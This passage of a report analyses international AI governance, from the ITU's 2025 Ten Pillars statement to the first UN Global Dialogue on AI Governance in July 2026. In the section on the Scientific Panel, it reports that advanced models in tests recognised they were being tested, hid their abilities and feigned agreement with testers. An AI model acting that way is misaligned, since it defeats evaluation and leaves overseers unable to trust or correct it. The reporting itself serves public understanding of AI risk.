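In her speech, Bogdan-Martin said that more than 100 countries had "no meaningful voice in global AI governance discussions", but she gave no source. The figure most likely comes from *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body. The report found that 118 countries had joined none of the seven prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, which included declarations from the G7 and the Bletchley Park summit.

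The count of 118 is based on membership, and several of the initiatives came from groups such as the G20 that most countries cannot join. It is good evidence that most governments had no part in the best-known agreements. Bogdan-Martin's version goes further, but all UN member states could take part in the two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI and in the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact. Some of them probably had little influence there, which the count does not measure. The presence of 169 countries at the summit does not show that the problem had gone away either, since a delegation can attend without affecting any rule.

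### The Ten Pillars

The main product of the day was the co-chairs' own two-page summary statement, which the ITU later titled "Ten Pillars for AI Governance". Governments did not negotiate, vote on or sign it, although the co-chairs wrote at the end that their points "represent the commitment of diverse stakeholders".

Three of the pillars are about participation. All countries should have a say in AI governance, inclusion should mean helping to shape rules as well as having internet access, and poorer countries should receive training, advice and money. Another three concern control of the technology through transparency about how systems work, technical standards and audits, and governance of computing power and large models. Three more are about method: practical measures, work within sectors such as health and farming, and national policies that fit together. Under the remaining pillar,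 governments should deal with AI's use of energy and water.

Few governments would object to any of this, partly because no pillar comes with a deadline, a budget or a responsible organisation. Bouverot said in her closing remarks that principles would "remain hollow" without practical tools. Al Mesmar's closing remarks, given half an hour after the last panel ended, consisted of five of the ten pillars almost word for word, so at least half of the text was probably ready before the discussions were over. This is common at such meetings, but it makes the statement a weak guide to what participants said.

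The pillar on computing power shows how much detail had disappeared since the ITU's 2024 report.

| Idea in the 2024 report | In the 2025 statement |
|---|---|
| Fairer access to computing power | Kept |
| Attention to energy use | Moved to the pillar on the environment |
| Cloud providers keep records, verify what large customers are doing and enforce the rules | Missing |
| Governments show one another how they use their computing power | Missing |
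| International cooperation to stop developers moving to countries with weaker supervision | Only a general call for compatible policies |

The co-chairs added risk assessments and accountability frameworks, without saying who should carry out the assessments or what should happen if a model fails. They also wrote that these measures, together with access to computing power, "ensure that powerful AI systems serve the public interest". Access cannot ensure that, because giving universities in Senegal more chips would be worthwhile but would not make a model trained in California any safer. A two-page statement has little room for mechanisms, but it could have included a sentence on cloud providers.

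The ITU suggested the pillars as an input to the UN Global Dialogue the following year.

### The white paper

The ITU published the technical detail in its annual report, released on 22 September 2025. The report's first part is a white paper, *Themes and Trends in AI Governance*. According to the ITU's acknowledgements, Sumaya Nur Adan led the drafting. Trager's Oxford team advised on the whole event.

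The white paper opens with AI agents, whose large-scale use could raise productivity but could also disrupt jobs and cause security failures that spread between systems. Only a handful of researchers were working on how to govern agents, a field the ITU described as still "in its infancy". The safety chapter covers companies' own precautions and their limitations, open models, and threats to human survival. It ends with verification, which the ITU presents as a way to reduce risks from AI. The paper also covers unofficial meetings between experts from different countries, which have produced joint statements on preventing misuse and loss of control. The ITU credits them with informing later talks between governments.

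Some of the paper was out of date when it appeared. It describes DeepSeek-V2 as China's best open-weight model, although DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and its better-known reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. The ITU also cited Mistral, from France, and Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates, as signs that leadership in open models was spreading to more regions. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese. Agents have advanced even faster, and they now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

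AI changes too quickly for an annual report to cover it well. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave this reason in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* for publishing an early update to their International AI Safety Report.

### A database, a training target and a count of projects

The summit as a whole had more tangible results than the Dialogue. The most useful may be the AI Standards Exchange Database, a catalogue of AI standards from the ITU, ISO, IEC and two other engineering bodies. Without it, a regulator looking for a standard on deepfakes would have to search each organisation's catalogue separately. It would be more useful if it also showed which standards companies follow. The joint ITU, ISO and IEC project on deepfakes, announced in 2024, also published two papers, one on technical standards and one on policy.

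The AI Skills Coalition, a training programme run by the ITU and its partners, aimed to teach AI skills to 10,000 people in 2025, mainly in developing countries. The musician will.i.am became its goodwill ambassador. The target was ambitious for the ITU, whose Japanese-funded project trained 253 people that year. But a few officials who can judge a contract for an AI system would be more useful to a ministry than 10,000 people taking a short online course.

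Bogdan-Martin also announced that UN bodies had reported 729 AI projects in 2024, up from 406 the year before. The UN's online directory has since grown to more than 800 projects. The increase shows that UN agencies are using or promoting AI more widely, though some of it may come from better reporting. These figures do not measure how many of the projects worked.

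## The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026

The UN General Assembly carried out the Compact's two main promises on AI on 26 August 2025, when it adopted resolution 79/325 (draft A/79/L.118) by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The resolution established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in which 40 experts assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting to discuss it. Costa Rica and Spain had steered the negotiations.

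Every member state can attend the Dialogue, along with companies, academics, engineers and civil society groups. The resolution lists seven subjects for discussion: safe AI, help for poorer countries, AI's social and economic effects, the compatibility of national rules, human rights, human oversight, and open software and models. Military AI is outside the Dialogue's scope, though Secretary-General António Guterres used his opening speech to call for a ban on autonomous weapons.

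Participants discuss cooperation and share experience, but they do not negotiate rules. The first meeting produced a summary by its two co-chairs. Expectations for the second are a little higher. Its co-chairs should work towards "common understandings" on priorities, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), an analysis from New York University's Center on International Cooperation.

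Several institutions shared the work on the first Dialogue. It took place beside the ITU's summit because the Compact called for a dialogue alongside existing UN meetings. A small delegation could attend the Dialogue, the summit and the WSIS Forum on one trip to Geneva.

| Who | Role in the 2026 Dialogue |
|---|---|
| President of the General Assembly | Appointed the two co-chairs |
| Co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia | Consulted governments and others, chaired the meeting and wrote the summary |
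| ITU and UNESCO | Coordinated the joint secretariat |
| UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies | Worked in the secretariat, and takes over its coordination for 2027 |
| Scientific Panel | Supplied evidence but recommended no policies |

The ITU seems to have given up its own governance day to make room for the UN dialogue. Its preview of the week, *July in Geneva brings critical global AI conversations*, mentions the "dedicated days" on AI policy at its last two summits but announces none for 2026. The ITU had offered the Ten Pillars as an input to the dialogue, but nobody mentioned them in the opening ceremony or the session on safe AI, and they do not appear among the four points of agreement that the co-chairs listed afterwards.

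### Three minutes each

On the first morning, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that more than 4,000 people had registered and more than 170 countries were present. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports the co-chairs' later, lower figures of more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs also counted over 60 ministers. About 30 nations sent no delegation, although Guterres spoke of 193 nations stepping through the door together.

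Much of the plenary consisted of prepared national statements. Ministers had three minutes each, heads of government and regional groups had five, and the organisers switched off the microphone when time ran out. The UN transcript, *Setting the Scene*, shows the Republic of Congo's foreign minister being cut off while explaining that the Dialogue helps to form a global consensus. The time limits let many countries speak but left ministers no time to respond to one another.

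The four thematic discussions mixed panels with statements from the floor. In the safe AI discussion, the facilitators also gave everyone four minutes to agree on a priority with a stranger, then collected the answers on Post-it notes. The ITU had used cards for a similar purpose in 2024.

Guterres made the most specific proposals of the opening. Under his voluntary AI Child Safety Pledge, companies would test any system that children can reach, with independent oversight. They would also stop their systems from generating sexual images of children, and connect children in distress with a person who can help. Guterres said private investors had spent almost half a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the previous year, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison. He promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a Global Fund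 for AI, which his advisory body had proposed before the Compact and which still needs donors.

### What the Scientific Panel found

The Scientific Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its members divided into seven working groups and wrote their preliminary report in about six weeks. Ressa described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" because it included only findings that all 40 members could agree on.

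Bengio told delegates that there were still no known technical guarantees that AI systems would follow human instructions, norms or laws. In tests, advanced models had recognised that they were being tested, hidden their abilities and pretended to agree with their testers. This makes testing less reliable, because a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently afterwards. Another panel member, Mennatallah El-Assady, said that safety checks depend on what developers are willing to show, because there are no standards for independent verification.

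Ressa gave the example of an advanced model that, about three months earlier, had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Engineers can use the same ability to repair software that attackers use to break in. The group on security cited studies in which attacks on AI coding agents had succeeded up to 84 per cent of the time.

Other harms came from ordinary translation errors. Machine translation into or from Tigrinya, a language with at least seven million speakers in Eritrea and Ethiopia, had turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides". AI developers cover only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages. The Panel found that at least 1,000 more already have the foundations they need to be covered, and much of this gap could therefore be closed.

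The Panel was more cautious about jobs and did not predict mass unemployment. Some American evidence pointed to falling employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, while Danish evidence showed almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. Most research on the economic effects covers rich countries and large firms, so it is a poor guide for countries where most people work informally.

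The benefits also depended on local conditions. In India, an AI system helped screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It prevented blindness because clinics could treat the patients it identified. A ministry that bought the software without also funding clinics could identify these patients but would be unable to treat them.

Bilge Demirköz, a physicist on the Panel, said that members had documented 40 governance models and sets of ethical guidelines, but that few had been tested, and that the companies developing the systems had done the testing. If so, governments came to Geneva to exchange best practices with little independent evidence of which ones work.

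### Making different rules fit together

The session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI was mainly about "interoperability", which here means making national rules compatible without making them identical. If it worked, a regulator in Kenya could use a safety test from Japan, and a company could prepare one set of documents for several countries.

Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, explained why this is difficult. His company had tried to build an AI model that would match the requirements of different rules, but struggled even with the term "transparency". In an international standard, it meant that a model's behaviour should be explainable, while under the EU's AI Act a company also had to keep logs and other evidence, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. Ahmed concluded that governments would have to compare individual requirements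 because a shared vocabulary would not be enough.

Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, was more optimistic. Japan and its partners had compared the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary G7 code for AI developers, with a Southeast Asian framework and found far more similarities than gaps. But Ahmed's experience suggests that some of those similarities may disappear once a company has to produce the evidence.

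Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the session, made the most useful proposal. She wanted countries to agree on a minimum before the next Dialogue: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports, and tests in several languages. An adviser to the United Arab Emirates had pointed out that regulators have no guaranteed way to learn of a safety failure in another country. Incident reporting would be a good place to start, because countries can share what went wrong without first agreeing on how to regulate AI.

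Pakistan's delegate said that countries without the means to test AI must accept other people's assurances that it is safe, a problem that compatible rules would not solve. Qinghua Lu, an Australian member of the Panel, described a partial remedy. Government AI safety institutes had tested language models together, using the same method but each working in different languages, and compared the results. More countries could join such exercises without building a full institute, though they would still depend on developers for access to the models.

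Leonardo Cervera Navas, who runs the office of the EU's data protection supervisor, went further than most speakers by calling for basic safety and ethical rules for AI that apply worldwide, as aviation rules do. He said flying is safe because the same rules apply in Kabul and New York. Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia argued against uniform regulation. Aviation has authorities that can ground an aircraft, but no delegate proposed giving the UN a similar power over AI.

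Ravin Thambapillai, head of the software company Credal, showed how quickly standards can spread when companies need them. The Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI systems to other software, went from announcement to near-universal use in about 18 months. But its designers left out proper controls on what an AI system is authorised to do and had to add them later. Companies adopted the protocol because it saved them work, and a safety standard that costs them money would probably spread more slowly.

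None of the companies that build the leading models spoke in this session, and neither did the American or Chinese government.

### China, the United States, Europe and the developing countries

China's industry minister backed the UN at the plenary as the main channel for global AI governance. He said that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, promised help for the global South, and praised Chinese open models for making AI cheaper. The offer appeals to countries that cannot afford to train their own models. It also benefits China, whose companies gain users and influence when other countries build on their work.

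Zambia's ambassador urged states to refrain from unilateral economic measures that break international law. She was speaking for a group of countries that works on AI training and capacity, through which China promised to provide its own assistance. She named no country, but American controls on the export of AI chips are the obvious target.

The United States did not speak during the first morning's government session, although it had let the 2025 resolution pass by consensus. Its position became clearer that autumn, when President Trump rejected international regulation of AI and his government tried to stop the ITU from working on AI governance. Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, seems to have expected such objections. She said that anyone who doubted that the UN was acting within its mandate should read the Charter, which commits members to cooperate on international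 problems.

The EU wanted AI governance based on international human rights law. European leaders disagreed on how far to go beyond that. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, said governments must be ready to make binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short, and gave military AI as his example. Estonia's president, Alar Karis, spoke of shared standards and cooperation "among democratic partners", although the forum's main advantage is that it is open to everyone.

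The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". It wanted permanent support for training, institutions and infrastructure, along with money and technology transfer. Bogantes said that Latin America and the Caribbean have over 660 million people but attract about 1 per cent of global investment in AI.

Developing countries asked for resources, and most agreed about money and skills, but they did not share a single position on safety. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, called for enforceable rules, audits and remedies, because voluntary principles "are not enough". Cambodia's minister was more worried that regulation would hold back useful AI.

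### The co-chairs' summary

The co-chairs published their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could do a great deal for development, but governments must weigh its benefits against its risks, and countries need capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine who can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
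- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a distinctive place to cooperate.

These points, like the Ten Pillars, are hard to oppose. They leave out independent testing and incident reporting, both of which the co-chairs of the session on safe AI had included in their closing remarks. The point about children is the most promising, because countries that disagree about almost everything else in AI policy could still agree on rules for chatbots that talk to children. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the G7's discussions that summer also produced commitments on child safety, including action against AI-generated sexual abuse material.

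Governments agree less on human rights than they appear to. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), three legal scholars compared the written statements and found that the one from the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Japan and Türkiye did not mention human rights either, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay did so explicitly. A Uruguayan diplomat had also delivered the Group of 77's statement, so Uruguay evidently held a view that the group did not express. These omissions do not establish opposition, since the statements were short and all these governments had accepted human rights as a subject of the Dialogue. But the scholars were right to doubt that governments share a starting point.

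### Is dialogue a substitute for rules?

Several participants feared that governments would talk about AI instead of regulating it. A Mexican academic called for a new international instrument with binding minimum standards, and Bangladesh wanted legal obligations alongside ethical ones. Algeria's minister complained that principles achieve little without mechanisms and measurable progress. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, also asked for financing and measurable progress in its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026).

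Gill replied that the Dialogue is not meant to work from the top down. He thought the UN's traditional model, which dates from the 1950s, suited some fields but not AI, and he wanted countries to learn directly from one another. For example, they could link their regulatory sandboxes so that regulators in several countries test a product together before companies release it widely. Estonia's ambassador, Rein Tammsaar, said the aim was to understand differences rather than eliminate them.

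This is a reasonable defence of a two-day meeting. The United States and China would probably not have accepted a resolution that let the Dialogue make rules, and the adopted resolution does not prevent governments from passing laws at home. But learning from one another helps more with incompatible paperwork than with the dangers Bengio described. A joint trial of a medical chatbot does not stop a company elsewhere from training a model it cannot control. The legal scholars noted that the statements contained very little on where governments should prevent AI from threatening peace and security. They saw more hope of commitments on access to technology, where the UN already has a mandate for development.

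Civil society took part in the programme, but not on equal terms. In the session on safe AI, the chairs alternated between governments and other speakers. Sam Gregory of WITNESS, a group that helps people document human rights abuses, proposed a working group on fake and authentic content before the next Dialogue. A researcher from an Indian centre on responsible AI could not get a visa in time, so a colleague read her statement and cited his own presence as evidence of the problem. The session's co-chair, Rebecca Finlay of the non-profit Partnership on AI, mentioned visas in her closing remarks. The next meeting will be in New York, where visas may be no easier to get.

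Civil society groups also met separately the day after the Dialogue ended. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), 180 people gathered at the Palais des Nations, the UN's Geneva headquarters, and discussed topics including how to build human rights into the processes that follow the Dialogue. Such a meeting can prepare good proposals, but governments have no duty to consider them.

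### A "Dialogue of the dialogues"

The complaint that there are too many AI forums is easy to support. Within a year of the Geneva meeting, a ministry could send people to China's AI conference in Shanghai in July 2026, the second UN Global Dialogue in May 2027, and the global AI summit that Switzerland will host in Geneva from 21 June 2027, following those in France and India. Lesotho can afford these trips less easily than the United States can.

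The organisers presented the Dialogue as a solution to this problem. Tammsaar called the global landscape "very, very fragmented" and argued that only the UN had the reach to bring the existing discussions together in a "Dialogue of the dialogues". The programme for the second afternoon included a 90-minute session with almost the same name, in which participants were to draw together the messages from the thematic discussions.

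The case is sound in principle, because the G7 can't speak for countries outside it and the UN can at least invite them. But the UN has not yet coordinated its own AI work. When its agencies presented their online directory of AI projects in Geneva, they reported 623 initiatives across 66 UN bodies, but only 87 of those initiatives involved more than one body, according to the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The Dialogue would reduce duplication if it led governments to merge or drop some of the other meetings, but so far it has replaced, at most, the ITU's governance day.

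The AI for Good Global Commission is yet another body working on AI governance. It shares its name with the ITU's summit, and its co-chairs are Paul Kagame, the president of Rwanda, and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution did not create it, and not every government has a seat on it. A commission led by a president and an executive may attract money and publicity more easily than a meeting of 163 delegations. But it has a weaker claim to say what the rules should be, particularly because Benioff's company sells AI agents.

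The second UN Global Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea as its co-chairs. They will have a new annual report from the Scientific Panel. Bogantes also proposed May as the deadline for shared terms, risk categories and incident reports.
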